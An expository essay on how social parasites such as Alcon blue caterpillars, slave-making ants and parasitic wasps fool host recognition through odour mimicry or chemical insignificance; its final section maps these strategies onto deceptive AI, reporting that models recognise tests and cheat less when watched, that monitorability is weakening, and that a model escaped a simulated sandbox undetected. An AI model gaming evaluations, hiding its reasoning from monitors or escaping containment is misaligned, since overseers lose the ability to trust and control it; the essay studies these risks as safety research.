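The Alcon blue, *Maculinea alcon*, is a cuckoo species whose caterpillars start life on the marsh gentian. In Denmark it has two hosts, *Myrmica rubra* and *Myrmica ruginodis*, which live in the same gentian patches. Yong reports in *Evolutionary arms race turns ants into babysitters for Alcon blue butterflies* that a small nest that takes in even a few caterpillars has more than a 50% chance of rearing no brood of its own. But gentians are rare and the ants are common, so most colonies never meet the butterfly.

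A close chemical match helps caterpillars exploit a colony, so an ant population whose odour moves away from theirs should suffer less. Nash and colleagues found signs of such a shift in *M. rubra*. Populations that lived with the butterfly smelled different from one another, while uninfected populations smelled much the same. If these differences had built up by chance, they should have appeared among the uninfected populations too. *M. ruginodis* populations had similar odours whether or not the butterfly was present.

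The likely reason is how the two ants breed. *M. rubra* colonies tend to reproduce by budding, in which part of a colony leaves to start a new nest nearby. Neighbouring colonies are therefore closely related, and queens mate with local males whose colonies have also faced the butterfly. *M. ruginodis* queens travel further and often mate with males from places without gentians. *Smell-wars between butterflies and ants* (2008) explains that genes from these places dilute any resistance that evolves where the butterfly lives.

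A simple model shows how strong this dilution can be. Suppose that, in a parasitised patch, ants with a resistance gene leave 1 + *s* offspring for every one left by ants without it. In each generation, a fraction *m* of the patch's genes comes from places where no ant is resistant. If each ant has only one copy of the gene, the share of ants with resistance settles at

*p* = 1 − *m*(1 + *s*) / *s*

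If resistance gives a 10% advantage (*s* = 0.1) and 2% of genes come from outside, 78% of the ants end up resistant. If 10% of genes come from outside, the formula gives a negative number, so resistance disappears even though it is useful. Some gene flow is still necessary, because an isolated population eventually runs out of variation for selection to act on.

The butterfly also seems to have adapted to local ants rather than to the host species in general. *Adoption of parasitic Maculinea alcon caterpillars* (2001) measured how long ants took to adopt caterpillars from different populations. Where the butterfly used a single host species, local ants of that species adopted its caterpillars fastest. This advantage disappeared with ants from other sites. Neither study followed populations over time, so they do not show that the ants changed first and the caterpillars followed.

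Nash and colleagues suggest that a second host gives the butterfly a refuge while its preferred host is resistant. Yong describes a site where *M. rubra* smelled very different but had no contact with the butterfly, and Nash thinks these ants may have won their arms race. But unless other evidence shows that the butterfly once lived there, the site could equally be an exception to the rule that uninfected populations smell alike. In CORDIS's *Study observes co-evolutionary arms race between caterpillar and ants*, Nash says the butterfly may also make *M. rubra* so rare in some areas that it has to live on *M. ruginodis* until *M. rubra* recovers. He said at the time that the team had not demonstrated this.

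Using two hosts may put caterpillars at a disadvantage. Ants took about ten times as long to adopt caterpillars from a population that used both species as caterpillars from populations with a single host. A later project compared *M. alcon* populations across Europe. Its preliminary results, in CORDIS's *Final publishable summary report*, suggest that caterpillars in two-host populations have a compromise odour, because their odours varied no more than those of caterpillars in one-host populations. An odour that matches neither ant well could explain the slow adoption.

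### An acorn ant and its slave-maker

*Temnothorax longispinosus* nests in hollow acorns, sticks and rock crevices in the forests of north-eastern North America, usually in colonies of a few dozen workers. Its main parasite is the slave-making ant *Temnothorax americanus*, formerly called *Protomognathus americanus*. Many parasites breed much faster than their hosts and so can evolve faster, but these two ants are close relatives with similar generation times. Jongepier (2015) argues in *Inter- and Intraspecific Variation in the Host Defence Portfolios of Temnothorax Ants* that the host should therefore be able to keep up with the parasite's evolution.

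Hosts that live with the slave-maker seem to have more varied odours. Jongepier and Foitzik (2016), in *Ant recognition cue diversity is higher in the presence of slavemaker ants*, compared more than 1,000 workers from 110 colonies in nine populations. They identified nine compounds associated with aggression and found that colonies differed more in these compounds where the slave-maker was present. Odours within a colony were no more varied than elsewhere, so workers could still recognise their nestmates. Jongepier and Foitzik argue against climate as the cause, because it would have changed the odour of whole populations and not the differences between colonies. A parasite cannot match every colony in a population this varied, and colonies with rare odours should be the hardest to match. Some birds' eggs vary in the same way, which makes them difficult for cuckoos to copy. A distinctive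 odour may also help hosts during raids, because slave-makers bring along enslaved *T. longispinosus* from neighbouring colonies.

The parasites also seem to vary from place to place. *Defenders' behavior and brain gene activity reflects origin of attacking slavemakers*, from Johannes Gutenberg University Mainz, reports that highly successful parasite populations carry only tiny amounts of the compounds hosts use to detect them. Hosts put up little defence against these parasites. The low amounts might be a response to better host recognition, but parasites with fewer cues could also become common because they succeed more often. Jongepier describes an earlier comparison of only two ant communities in which the more successful slave-makers matched their local host more closely, so success may not always depend on having fewer cues.

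### Ten populations in one laboratory

In a larger study, *Climate and parasite pressure jointly shape traits mediating the coevolution*, Collin, Macit and colleagues (2025) tested whether such differences vary with parasite prevalence or with climate. They collected both species at ten sites between Maine and West Virginia, up to 1,000 kilometres apart. They measured parasite prevalence as the slave-maker's share of the two species' colonies at each site, using records from several years. For climate, they combined 18 measures of temperature and rainfall into a score running from warm and dry to cold and wet.

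The team kept the colonies at 21 °C for more than a year, so most of the host workers they tested had never experienced the climate or parasites of their home site. They then set up a small group from each of 15 host colonies per site, with ten workers, five larvae, a few eggs and a queen if there was one. Each group met three intruders, at least a week apart: a nestmate, a host worker from another colony at the same site, and a slave-maker from that site. The researchers filmed each encounter for ten minutes and recorded what every ant was doing at 20-second intervals. They analysed 396 of the 450 trials.

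Hosts were about twice as likely to attack a slave-maker as a foreign ant of their own species, and rarely attacked nestmates. They also picked up their brood more often when the intruder was a slave-maker. The table shows how the ants' behaviour and hydrocarbons varied between sites.

| Trait | Link with climate | Link with parasite prevalence |
|---|---|---|
| Host aggression | Higher in ants from cold, wet sites | Possibly higher where parasites were common (*p* = 0.09) |
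| Hosts picking up brood when a slave-maker entered | More frequent in ants from warm, dry sites | No clear link |
| Slave-maker aggression | Higher in ants from warm, dry sites | No clear link |
| Host's overall hydrocarbon profile | Varied with climate | No clear link |
| Slave-maker's mix of linear alkanes | No clear link | Varied with prevalence |
| Share of compounds linked to attacks on slave-makers, in both species | Higher at warm, dry sites | Possibly higher where parasites were common (*p* = 0.05) |
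| Differences between host colonies in recognition cues | No clear link | No clear link |

The results matched neither of the earlier chemical patterns. Host colonies were no more chemically varied where the parasite was common, and slave-makers from those places had, if anything, more of the relevant compounds. The slave-makers were also no closer in odour to hosts from their own site than to hosts from other sites, as would be expected if each population had evolved to copy its local hosts. The studies may disagree partly because they counted different compounds as recognition cues. Only three of the compounds that Collin and colleagues linked to aggression between host colonies were among the nine that Jongepier and Foitzik counted.

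Hosts may also use different compounds to recognise different enemies. Collin and colleagues linked 27 compounds to attacks on slave-makers and 20 to attacks on foreign ants of the same species, with only nine on both lists. None was a linear alkane. Seven of the 27 occur only on the host, so workers might respond to missing compounds as well as foreign ones. But the team selected the compounds because they correlated with aggression, and experiments would have to confirm that ants respond to them.

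### Warm sites have more parasites

In Johannes Gutenberg University Mainz's *Climate shapes arms race between ants and their social parasites* (2025), senior author Susanne Foitzik says climate explains the ants' behaviour better than parasite prevalence does. The statistics support this, but they do not establish that climate caused the differences. The slave-maker was more common at warm, dry sites, and the correlation between prevalence and the climate score was −0.78, so climate accounts for about 61% of the variation in prevalence. With only ten sites, there are few warm places with few parasites or cold places with many, which makes it hard to separate the two effects.

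If parasites cause hosts to evolve a tendency to flee, and parasites do best in warm places, then hosts from warm places would flee more. Climate could then predict fleeing better than parasite prevalence does if researchers measured climate more accurately. Climate records cover 30 years, while estimates of prevalence depend on how many colonies people happened to find. The *p*-values may also make the effect of climate look more certain than it is, because the statistical models did not treat site as a separate source of variation, and hundreds of trials provided only ten values for climate.

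The same pattern of host behaviour can be explained by parasites or by climate. In earlier work across up to 17 populations of two host species, Jongepier found that colonies from heavily parasitised places fought slave-makers less and evacuated their nests more, and attributed this to the parasite. Collin and colleagues found the same behaviour at warm sites, where the parasite is also common, and attributed it mainly to climate.

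Host defences may also affect how common parasites are. Jongepier found fewer slave-makers where hosts resisted the secretion that makes nestmates fight. If good defences keep parasites rare, hosts in places with few parasites could be the better defended ones, and simply comparing them with hosts in places with many parasites would give a misleading picture of how parasites affect their hosts.

The ants had spent a year in the laboratory, so direct experience of their home site is unlikely to explain the differences, and Collin and colleagues conclude that the differences evolved. However, the queens came from the field, and conditions early in their lives could still have affected their offspring. Rearing several generations in the laboratory would help to rule this out. To separate the effects of climate and parasites, researchers would need to either study more sites that break the usual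 pattern or follow populations as the slave-maker spreads into new areas.

### Genes for smelling and signalling

In a companion study, *Genomic Signatures of Selection Across Climate Gradients and a Geographic Mosaic*, Macit, Collin and colleagues (2025) looked for signs of selection in the ants' DNA. At each of the same ten sites, they sequenced one ant from each of about 15 colonies per species. They then searched for genetic variants whose frequency changed with climate, parasite prevalence or the ants' own traits.

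In the host, variants in an odour receptor gene were associated with climate, and in both species, variants in such genes were associated with the average length of the linear alkanes in the ants' waxy coat. The genes for detecting odours and those for making the coat may therefore evolve together. But the team found no variants associated with the recognition cues identified by Collin and colleagues, perhaps because the sample was too small for such variable traits.

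In an earlier study of the host alone, Macit found stronger genetic signals for climate than for parasite prevalence. After removing every gene linked to both, Macit still found some smell and taste receptor genes associated with the parasite. This step reduces the risk of mistaking an effect of climate for one of parasites, but it also discards any gene that both have acted on.

Macit and colleagues found 167 genes in the host's head, which includes the antennae and brain, whose activity varied with the parasite's prevalence, and 49 whose activity varied with climate. One of the 167 makes a protein that binds odour molecules. In the slave-maker's head, only one gene's activity varied with prevalence. The ants had spent eight months in the laboratory, so the differences were probably not a reaction to recent raids. This is better evidence than the behavioural trials provide that hosts have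 evolved in response to the slave-maker, though the link between climate and prevalence limits it too.

Some of the strongest associations between host genes and slave-maker prevalence were in immune genes that normally help insects detect bacteria. It is not clear how these genes would protect a colony from another ant. Warm sites might also have more harmful bacteria, which could produce the same association without any effect of the slave-maker.

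### What holds hosts back

Hosts cannot simply become stricter, because workers that reject intruders more readily also attack more of their nestmates. In large colonies with several queens, greater genetic diversity blurs the common odour, and Csata (2017) notes that workers therefore have to tolerate a margin of error. Solazzo, Moritz and Settele (2014), in *The social parasite Phengaris (Maculinea) nausithous affects genetic diversity*, point out that genetic diversity should help hosts respond to parasites but might also make their colonies easier to infiltrate. Collin and colleagues found that *T. longispinosus* colonies had more queens where the slave-maker was common, perhaps because a colony with a spare queen can survive losing one. If the extra queens make the colony's odour more varied, they could also make intruders harder to recognise.

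Selection for better defences is weak if few colonies meet the parasite. *T. americanus* made up between 2 and 16% of colonies at the ten sites. Jongepier argues that such figures understate the danger, because one slave-maker colony can raid many others in a year. For example, if ten of 100 colonies belong to slave-makers and each raids three different hosts in a summer, they raid a third of the 90 host colonies. At the same rate, two slave-maker colonies would raid only six of 98. An effective defence can also reduce selection for further defences by making the parasite rare, an effect biologists call strategy-blocking.

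Gene flow limits *T. longispinosus* less clearly than *M. ruginodis*. F_ST measures genetic differences between populations, from 0 when they have the same gene frequencies to 1 when they share no variants. It averaged 0.021 for the host and 0.055 for the slave-maker, so host populations are very similar overall. Yet some genes varied with parasite prevalence. Macit and colleagues argue that strong selection can change particular genes locally even when the rest of the genome stays mixed.

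A more distinctive odour may also make a host dry out faster, because branched compounds waterproof less well than linear alkanes. Collin and colleagues found that hosts from warm, dry sites had fewer linear alkanes, not more as they had expected. The researchers suggest that these hosts gave up some waterproofing for better recognition because parasites are common there, but they did not measure the ants' water loss. Hosts from warm sites were also less aggressive, so any improvement in recognition did not lead to more attacks, though it might help workers notice a slave-maker early enough to flee.

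### Flight and other defences

Workers can save part of the brood without defeating the raiders by picking up larvae and leaving the nest. They still need some warning, and the hosts that Collin and colleagues studied clearly distinguished slave-makers from other intruders. But in a real raid, the fighting could alert a colony even if the first slave-maker entered unnoticed. Fleeing may also work better than fighting against a parasite whose secretion makes defenders attack one another.

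Other defences could reduce the damage however good the parasite's disguise is. A colony with several queens, spread over more than one nest, is less likely to lose everything in one raid. Colonies may also benefit from workers that can change jobs. In *Fitness costs of worker specialization for ant societies*, Jongepier and Foitzik (2016) recorded the behaviour of 3,842 workers and used these records to alter how specialised the workforce was in 102 *T. longispinosus* colonies. Strictly specialised colonies grew and reproduced less in a year with slave raids. In the field, colonies from places with slave-makers were less specialised than those from places without them. A flexible workforce could have evolved for other reasons, since it should help with any sudden loss of workers.

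Once slave-makers have stolen the brood, hosts have few options. Enslaved workers sometimes kill their captors' young, which could protect relatives in nearby colonies by reducing later raids. Jongepier thinks this benefit is probably small compared with avoiding capture, which would explain why most known host defences act before or during a raid.

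## When parasites copy and when they go without a signature

The parasites described so far differ in host, climate and ancestry, so it is hard to say why one copies its host's odour and another carries almost none. The reasons are easier to see when we compare two parasites that share a host, or one parasite before and after its odour changes. The wasp *Polistes atrimandibularis* allows both comparisons.

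### One parasite through a summer

A *Polistes atrimandibularis* queen enters a nest of *P. biglumis* in June or early July, before any host workers have emerged. For about a month she lives with only the foundress, the female who built the nest, and after that she needs the foundress's offspring to help rear her own. Bagnères, Lorenzi and colleagues described how the queen's hydrocarbon blend changes over the summer. *The result of an arms race* (Lorenzi 2006) compares the amount of hydrocarbons on the queen with the amount on her host.

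| Time | The parasite's blend | Amount compared with the host |
|---|---|---|
| Before invasion | Rich in alkenes, which the host lacks | 22% |
| First days in the nest | Alkenes decline, but the blend still differs from the host's | – |
| About a month after invasion | Indistinguishable from the host's | 58% (mid-season) |
| When her own offspring emerge | Alkenes return, and the blend is intermediate | – |
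| About three months after invasion | The original blend returns, and she dies soon afterwards | 290% (end of season) |

The parasite queen takes control of the foundress while the two still smell different, so she doesn't need to copy the host's odour to get in or to dominate one wasp. Her odour fully matches the host's at about the time the first host workers emerge. Bagnères and colleagues think the match secures the workers' cooperation, because they cannot tell the parasite from their own mother. The copy is specific to the colony. In field tests, residents accepted their own parasite as a nestmate, but colonies of the same species rejected parasites from other nests.

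The month's delay in *Polistes atrimandibularis* might have a simpler cause: a large change takes a long time. Two related parasites, *Polistes sulcifer* and *Polistes semenowi*, invade *Polistes dominula* and match their host sooner. *P. sulcifer* starts to change within 90 minutes and matches its host in three days, while *P. semenowi* does so within 15 days. Before invasion, *P. sulcifer* has only one compound that its host lacks and *P. semenowi* has none, whereas *P. atrimandibularis* has a whole class of them. But host workers can emerge soon after these two species invade, so selection for a quick match would produce the same pattern. Three species are too few to separate the explanations.

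It is also unclear where the new compounds come from. *P. sulcifer* and *P. semenowi* stroke the comb with their abdomens soon after they enter, which could transfer hydrocarbons from the comb's surface to their bodies. *P. atrimandibularis* rarely does this. When Lorenzi reviewed the evidence in 2006, nobody had tested whether any of the three takes the compounds from its host or makes them itself.

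Experiments with dead wasps suggest that a lack of odour can protect an intruder. Residents did not reject a dead stranger after researchers washed off its hydrocarbons with solvent. But hosts attack live *P. atrimandibularis* queens even though these queens have only a thin coat of hydrocarbons. The coat stays thin even when the queen's blend matches the colony's and she should have less need to avoid detection.

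A copied odour can also contain information that a missing odour cannot. After invading, *P. sulcifer* females have the profile of a dominant foundress rather than a subordinate one, even when experimenters removed the dominant foundress beforehand. This might help the parasite suppress reproduction by the host's workers, though as of 2006 there was no evidence that workers use the profile to judge rank.

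### A thief in the same nests

*Mutilla europaea*, a wasp known as a velvet ant, also enters *P. biglumis* nests but doesn't join the colony. In *Cleptoparasites, social parasites and a common host*, Uboni, Bagnères and colleagues (2012) class it as a cleptoparasite, an animal that steals food, and compare its chemical coat with that of *P. atrimandibularis*.

The velvet ant chemically resembled a *P. atrimandibularis* queen before invasion. Both had lower concentrations of recognition cues and a smaller share of branched alkanes than the host. After invasion, the queen's share of branched hydrocarbons was as large as her host's. Uboni and colleagues infer that having few cues helps a parasite visit a nest and that mimicry helps it live there.

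A resident parasite might need a better disguise than a thief because it meets workers more often. Suppose that each time a worker touches a parasite, there is a 1% chance she recognises it as an intruder. A thief that has 20 contacts has an 18% chance of being recognised at least once. A resident that has 2,000 contacts is almost certain to be recognised, and would need a risk of only 0.01% per contact to be as safe as the thief. This calculation treats every contact as independent, so it overstates the resident's risk if workers get used to a parasite they meet often. Being ignored is also not enough for a resident that relies on workers for food.

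The inference also fits *Polyergus* queens, which enter with almost no hydrocarbons and later smell like their hosts. But the evidence from *Polistes biglumis* nests only compares the chemistry of two species. It doesn't show that a velvet ant with more odour would be attacked more, or that a resident parasite would fail if it didn't copy its host's odour.

The alkenes are a further difficulty because both parasites have a larger share of them than the host when they enter, and a worker that rejects foreign cues should react to them. *Nestmate Recognition in Social Insects* suggests that a small total amount could compensate for the short chains in the *P. atrimandibularis* blend, which are also conspicuous, and it could compensate for the alkenes too.

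The beetle *Sternocoelis hispanus* mimics its host ant, *Aphaenogaster senilis*, and has no less hydrocarbon than the ant. Silverfish that live with the same ant have less hydrocarbon, with more linear and fewer branched alkanes. Both guests associate closely with ants, so whether a parasite visits the nest or lives in it cannot easily explain why only the beetle fully copies the ant's hydrocarbons.

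### Specialists and generalists with an army ant

The guests of the army ant *Eciton burchellii* differ in how closely they live with it. In *Chemical and behavioral integration of army ant-associated rove beetles*, von Beeren, Brückner and colleagues (2018) compared two groups of rove beetles at La Selva Biological Station in Costa Rica. The specialists, *Ecitophya* and *Ecitomorpha*, have ant-shaped bodies, live inside the colony and eat the ants' prey. The generalists, *Tetradonia*, look like ordinary rove beetles, stay mostly at the edge of the colony or in its refuse, and eat the ants themselves.

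Researchers collected guests from 58 colonies of six *Eciton* species. Each of the four specialist species occurred with only one ant species, while *Tetradonia* species use between two and six.

To compare how the ants reacted, the researchers put beetles from one *E. burchellii* colony, one at a time, into a box with about 100 workers from the same colony. They gave each beetle 30 seconds to settle, then watched it for a minute. They also tested workers of another army ant, *Eciton hamatum*, and then measured the hydrocarbons on the animals. The most abundant compound on medium-sized *E. burchellii* workers was the alkene 9-tricosene, which made up 58% of their hydrocarbon blend.

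| | Specialist beetles | Generalist beetles | *E. hamatum* workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animals observed | 46 | 14 | 10 |
| Contacts with workers per minute | 37 | 3.5 | 23 |
| Attacks per minute | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| Share of 9-tricosene | 38 to 55% | 24 to 33% | 75% |

Specialists sought out the ants, and the two often groomed each other. A statistical model could hardly distinguish the specialists' hydrocarbon blend from that of the host's larvae and small and medium workers. Generalists hid in crevices. Their blend matched the host's less closely and varied more between individuals, and they had a lower concentration of hydrocarbons than the ants or the specialists.

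The close match therefore occurs in the beetles that live inside the colony, as it does in the wasps. But the test cannot show that the match protects these specialists, because workers attacked neither group of beetles. Outside this test, von Beeren and colleagues occasionally saw ants attack generalists but never specialists. An experiment that changed the specialists' odour would test more directly whether the match protects them.

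Avoiding contact is probably not the only reason the generalists escaped attack. *E. hamatum* workers received about one attack for every four contacts. At that rate, the 14 generalists would have received about 13 attacks, but they received none. Their hydrocarbon proportions don't explain the difference, because their share of 9-tricosene was further from the host's than that of *E. hamatum*. Their low concentration of hydrocarbons and their lack of any compound foreign to the host could both have helped. The comparison is only suggestive, though, because the generalists also behave differently from ants.

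Both groups probably get their hydrocarbons from the ants, the specialists through constant contact and the generalists while handling and eating their prey. This has been hard to test in the specialists because they die within days of leaving the colony and nobody had found their young.

Von Beeren and colleagues interpret the results as a trade-off, in which a parasite that fits one host closely can use fewer hosts. The beetles are only weak evidence for this, because each group consists of close relatives and so provides little more than one example. If specialists do acquire their odour, the odour may not be what limits them to one ant species. *Sceptobius* beetles can take on the blend of a second species, and the bodies and behaviour of the army ant specialists may suit only one host.

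### A spider that can lose its copy

The silverfish *Malayatelura ponerophila* needs the odour it takes from the army ant *Leptogenys distinguenda*, whose workers attack it once that odour has faded. A small spider, *Gamasomorpha maschwitzi*, steals food from the same ant. In *Social integration of macroparasites in ant societies*, von Beeren (2011) tested whether the spider depends on the host's odour as much as the silverfish does. The spider experiments also appeared in a journal article, *The social integration of a myrmecophilous spider* (Hashim, Witte and von Beeren, 2012).

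The spider also takes hydrocarbons from the ants. It often sits on top of workers and rubs its legs over them and then over its own body. In a labelling test like the earlier one with silverfish, spiders picked up a median of 3.4 nanograms of the labelled hydrocarbon per square millimetre, compared with 7.5 for silverfish.

The spiders carry very little hydrocarbon even when they live with the colony, with a median of 4 nanograms per square millimetre compared with 112 for the workers. After nine days without ants, the spiders' median had fallen to 0.16, and von Beeren could detect only eight compounds across all of them, down from 35.

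Von Beeren then tested how workers reacted to the spiders, using the same procedure as for the silverfish. The table compares spiders and silverfish from one colony. A similarity of 100 would mean the guest had the same profile as the average worker.

| Guest | Similarity to workers | Attacks by workers |
|---|---|---|
| Silverfish kept with ants | 18.0 | Few |
| Isolated silverfish | 5.4 | Significantly more |
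| Spiders kept with ants | 4.3 | Few |
| Isolated spiders | 0.4 | Few |

Spiders that had not been isolated resembled the ants chemically no more closely than isolated silverfish did, yet workers mostly left the spiders alone. Isolation made little difference, although workers touched isolated spiders with their antennae more often and ignored them less often. Von Beeren takes this extra inspection as a sign that the spider's odour still helps it. The experiment included only ten isolated spiders and 13 others, so it could have missed a small increase in attacks.

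The spider's behaviour may explain much of its success. When ants attack, it stays still until they stop, while the silverfish runs, as prey would. The spider also touches workers with long, thin, hairy legs that might feel like an ant's. Nobody has tested these ideas by changing how a spider moves or how it feels to the ants.

Chemical insignificance is another possible explanation. If the index used amounts, a guest with 4 nanograms per square millimetre would score only about 7 against a worker with 112, even with perfect proportions. The spider's low score may therefore reflect the small quantity of hydrocarbons it carries more than their composition. The isolated silverfish that von Beeren and colleagues tested earlier had about three times as much per square millimetre as an ordinary spider, which may have been enough for workers to notice an incomplete odour. If the spiders carried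 too little to provoke attack even before isolation, losing most of their hydrocarbons would make little difference. Adding host hydrocarbons to spiders in small steps, in both the right and the wrong proportions, would help test this.

### Tolerance without a match

Hosts sometimes tolerate animals that have plenty of odour but do not smell like them. The daughters of *P. atrimandibularis* emerge with alkenes that their hosts lack. Any colony that has a parasite accepts newly emerged daughters, but colonies without one reject them. The daughters are the same in both cases, so the difference must come from the hosts' experience.

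Lorenzi proposes that host workers learn the parasite's odour from the nest. Young paper wasps learn their colony's odour from the hydrocarbons on the comb, and the invading queen adds her alkenes to the comb. Workers that emerge on that comb would accept both host and parasite odours.

Later measurements complicate this account. Elia, Blancato and colleagues (2017, *Nest signature changes throughout colony cycle and after social parasite invasion*) analysed small pieces of paper taken each week from wild *P. biglumis* nests in the western Alps, 40 with a parasite and 15 without. Alkenes appeared on the paper in the week after invasion, declined towards mid-July, and returned when the parasite's offspring began to emerge. Host offspring start to emerge in mid-July, so the first of them may meet very little of the parasite's odour on the comb. They could learn it later, since adult workers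 can update their template. They probably have to update it anyway, because the amount of hydrocarbon on the nests rose about sevenfold over 80 days.

Elia and colleagues also suggest that the alkenes might calm the hosts or disrupt their learning. In preliminary observations, foundresses exposed to alkenes showed a weaker alarm response.

Some wasps that only occasionally take over nests seem to rely on scent-marking them. When *Polistes nimphus* females take over a nest of their own species, they come to smell like the colony. In the nests of other species, they cannot match the host's odour, so they put their own on the comb. Lorenzi suggests that marking came first in the evolution of these parasites, and that mimicry evolved because host workers often rebelled. Young wasps may learn from a marked nest to accept the usurper, but marking is less effective at deceiving wasps that already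 know the old odour.

Ants of different species can also share a nest without sharing a hydrocarbon blend. On Borneo, *Crematogaster modiglianii* nests with *Camponotus rufifemur*, which has a red and a black variety with almost no hydrocarbons in common. *Crematogaster* workers generally tolerated the variety they lived with and attacked the other. They did not clearly distinguish their own partners from ants of the same variety in other nests, so they had apparently become familiar with a type of odour rather than with particular nestmates. But in the American ant gardens, ants tolerate only partners from their own garden.

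The two Bornean ant species do share some surface compounds. These are unusual steroids, in proportions that are similar in both species within a nest but differ between nests. *Crematogaster* probably supplies them. If these steroids were the main reason for tolerance, however, workers should have treated ants from other nests as strangers.

Most guests of red wood ants do not mimic their host's recognition cues, according to earlier work that von Beeren and colleagues cite in the army ant study. Many of these guests use several hosts, and some may survive by keeping away from workers or defending themselves, so a mismatch is not always evidence of familiarity.

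### The strategies compared

Among guests that match their hosts, taking hydrocarbons is more common than making them, according to Lenoir (2013). Four species of *Trichopsenius*, beetles that live with termites, were among the first guests known to make their own copies of their hosts' hydrocarbons. *Sternocoelis* beetles, which live with ants, also make their own. In the table, (E) marks a result that experiments support in at least one species, and (I) marks an inference.

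| | Absence of cues | Acquired mimicry | Biosynthetic mimicry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information about the host's odour that the parasite needs | Very little, though it must lack the compounds that provoke its host (I) | None in advance, because contact supplies the blend (E) | An inherited ability to make compounds that suit the host (E) |
| Number of possible hosts | Potentially many (I) | More than one if their odours are similar (E), though some parasites use only one in nature | Usually one, or a few that smell alike (E) |
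| Main cost | Faster water loss (E in a free-living beetle, I in parasites) | Repeated contact with dangerous hosts (E) | Resources spent on making the compounds (I) |
| How it fails | Workers see or feel the intruder, or smell what odour remains (I) | The copy fades away from the host (E) | Fewer parasites survive with the wrong host, especially when food is short (E) |
| Decision rule it defeats | Undesirable-present (E with washed dead wasps, I with live parasites) | Undesirable-present, desirable-present and overall match, if the copy is close (I) | The same three rules if the copy is close; a rough copy needs a tolerant host (I) |

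## What the contrast suggests about detecting deception in AI systems

A developer deciding whether an AI model is safe has a problem somewhat like an ant worker's, because the developer has to judge the model by what can be observed, and a model with hidden aims might look the same as a trustworthy one. The analogy with insect odours can suggest questions about AI, but answering them requires research on AI.

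### Earlier comparisons

Researchers have borrowed ideas about deception from biology. *Alignment of Language Agents* (2021) bases its definition of AI deception on Searcy and Nowicki's 2005 work on animal communication. *AI Deception* (2025) also draws on studies of animal signals, and counts behaviour as deceptive if it creates false beliefs and leads to outcomes that fit the system's objectives. Neither definition requires proof that the system intends to deceive.

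Ferrara (2026), in *Defeat Devices in AI Systems*, likens models that behave differently during tests to prey that hide from predators. A camouflaged animal doesn't need to know that it is hiding, because predators have eaten the more visible ones. Ferrara argues that training could similarly favour concealment by rewarding whatever does well in evaluations. Ferrara describes the analogy as structural and does not claim that models have biological fitness or mental states.

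The contrast between copying and hiding also appears outside biology. The military strategists Bell and Whaley divided deception into simulation, or "showing the false", and dissimulation, or "hiding the true", according to *Deceptive Reinforcement Learning for Privacy-Preserving Planning* (2021). In *Hacking the Colony*, Aswale, López and colleagues (2022) name insignificance, camouflage and mimicry as the main ways guests get into ant colonies. They simulate a colony of 1,024 ants in which a few lay false food trails that the others cannot distinguish from real ones. When the false trails never faded, four saboteurs (0.39% of the colony) cut the food collected per forager to 5% of normal.

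Aswale and colleagues studied robot swarms, and none of these works applies the contrast between mimicry and insignificance to AI models with hidden aims. The mapping in the table is therefore a new proposal.

| In the colony | In AI development |
|---|---|
| Colony | The developer, including the people and programs that check its models |
| Intruder | A model with aims its developer did not intend |
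| Label | What the checks can observe: answers, actions, written reasoning and internal activity |
| Template | The developer's picture of a trustworthy model |
| Chemical mimicry | Behaving in tests as a trustworthy model would |
| Chemical insignificance | Leaving nothing that a monitor is built to flag |
| Undesirable-present rule | A monitor that raises an alarm at warning signs |
| Desirable-present rule | A demand for positive evidence that the model is safe |

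### What a perfect copy can and cannot do

In the earlier worked example, the good copy passed every decision rule. A model that copied a trustworthy one perfectly in every check would also pass. A monitor would find no warning signs, and a developer asking for evidence of good behaviour would get it. Stricter standards wouldn't help, because they would reject the trustworthy model as often as the copy.

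A parasite such as a caterpillar can smell exactly like ant brood and still eat the colony's food, because its odour is separate from its behaviour. By contrast, developers largely judge a model by its behaviour, which is also how it could cause harm. A model that behaved like a trustworthy one in every situation would do no harm, whatever its aims. A dangerous model that passes the tests must therefore behave differently in some situation they do not cover.

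Ferrara's definition of a "defeat device", a term from car regulation, describes this kind of difference. The best-known example is the Volkswagen software that detected emissions tests and reduced pollution only while they lasted. An AI system has a defeat device if some feature of its input distinguishes tests from ordinary use, its behaviour changes with that feature, and the change is undisclosed and improves its test results.

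### Recognising a test

Recent models often recognise that they are being tested. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, discusses findings on this that Anthropic published in November 2026 about its model Claude Mythos 5.2. Anthropic reviewed transcripts of automated tests using interpretability tools, which examine a model's internal activity, and a judge scored each transcript from 1 to 10. A score of at least 6 meant that the model had internally treated the situation as a test and that this had influenced one of its choices. Mythos 5.2 reached that score in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for an earlier model, Claude Opus 5.5.

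The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) also tested Mythos 5.2 before its release. In one test, the model considered whether it was being evaluated in 96% of runs, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings.

Recognising a test is harmless if the model behaves the same way anyway. In cheema's view, Anthropic said little about how much this awareness changes the model's behaviour, or in which direction. A small outside experiment on a related model, Claude Fable 5.2, suggests that the effect can be large. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave the model a task on which it often cheated, with and without an opening line saying that the task was part of a benchmark measuring behaviour. The line reduced cheating from 34% of runs to 7%, compared with a drop from 57% to 53% for the previous version, Fable 5.1.

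Good behaviour that depends on recognising a test is the closest AI counterpart to mimicry. But peralice calls the result very tentative, and the comparison used only one task. The added line may also have made it clearer to the model that cheating was unwelcome. Neither this experiment nor Anthropic's scores show that the models have hidden aims.

### Leaving little to find

Developers also use monitors, which are often AI models themselves, to review what a model does and the reasoning it writes as it works. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) defines monitorability as the extent to which monitors can catch a particular system. In the technical report behind it, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) conclude that many of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening, some faster than they had expected.

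One of these properties is that models need to write down their reasoning to solve hard problems. 凤凰网 reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, without writing out its working, solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. Earlier models could manage only problems that would take about six minutes. As models do more without writing anything down, monitors have less reasoning to read.

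A model that writes little resembles a chemically insignificant parasite, but writing little is not evidence of concealment. The model may not need to write more, just as a callow (a newly emerged adult) has a thin chemical coat because it is young.

Another AISI experiment used a monitor that saw only the model's actions. Researchers asked models to break out of a simulated sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what a model can reach. In the least protected sandbox, 45% of Mythos 5.2's attempts succeeded without setting off an alarm, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. These figures exclude runs in which the model refused to try, which were 64% of Mythos 5.2's runs. The researchers tested a pre-release version with its safeguards switched off, so the result does not show how often the released model would escape undetected.

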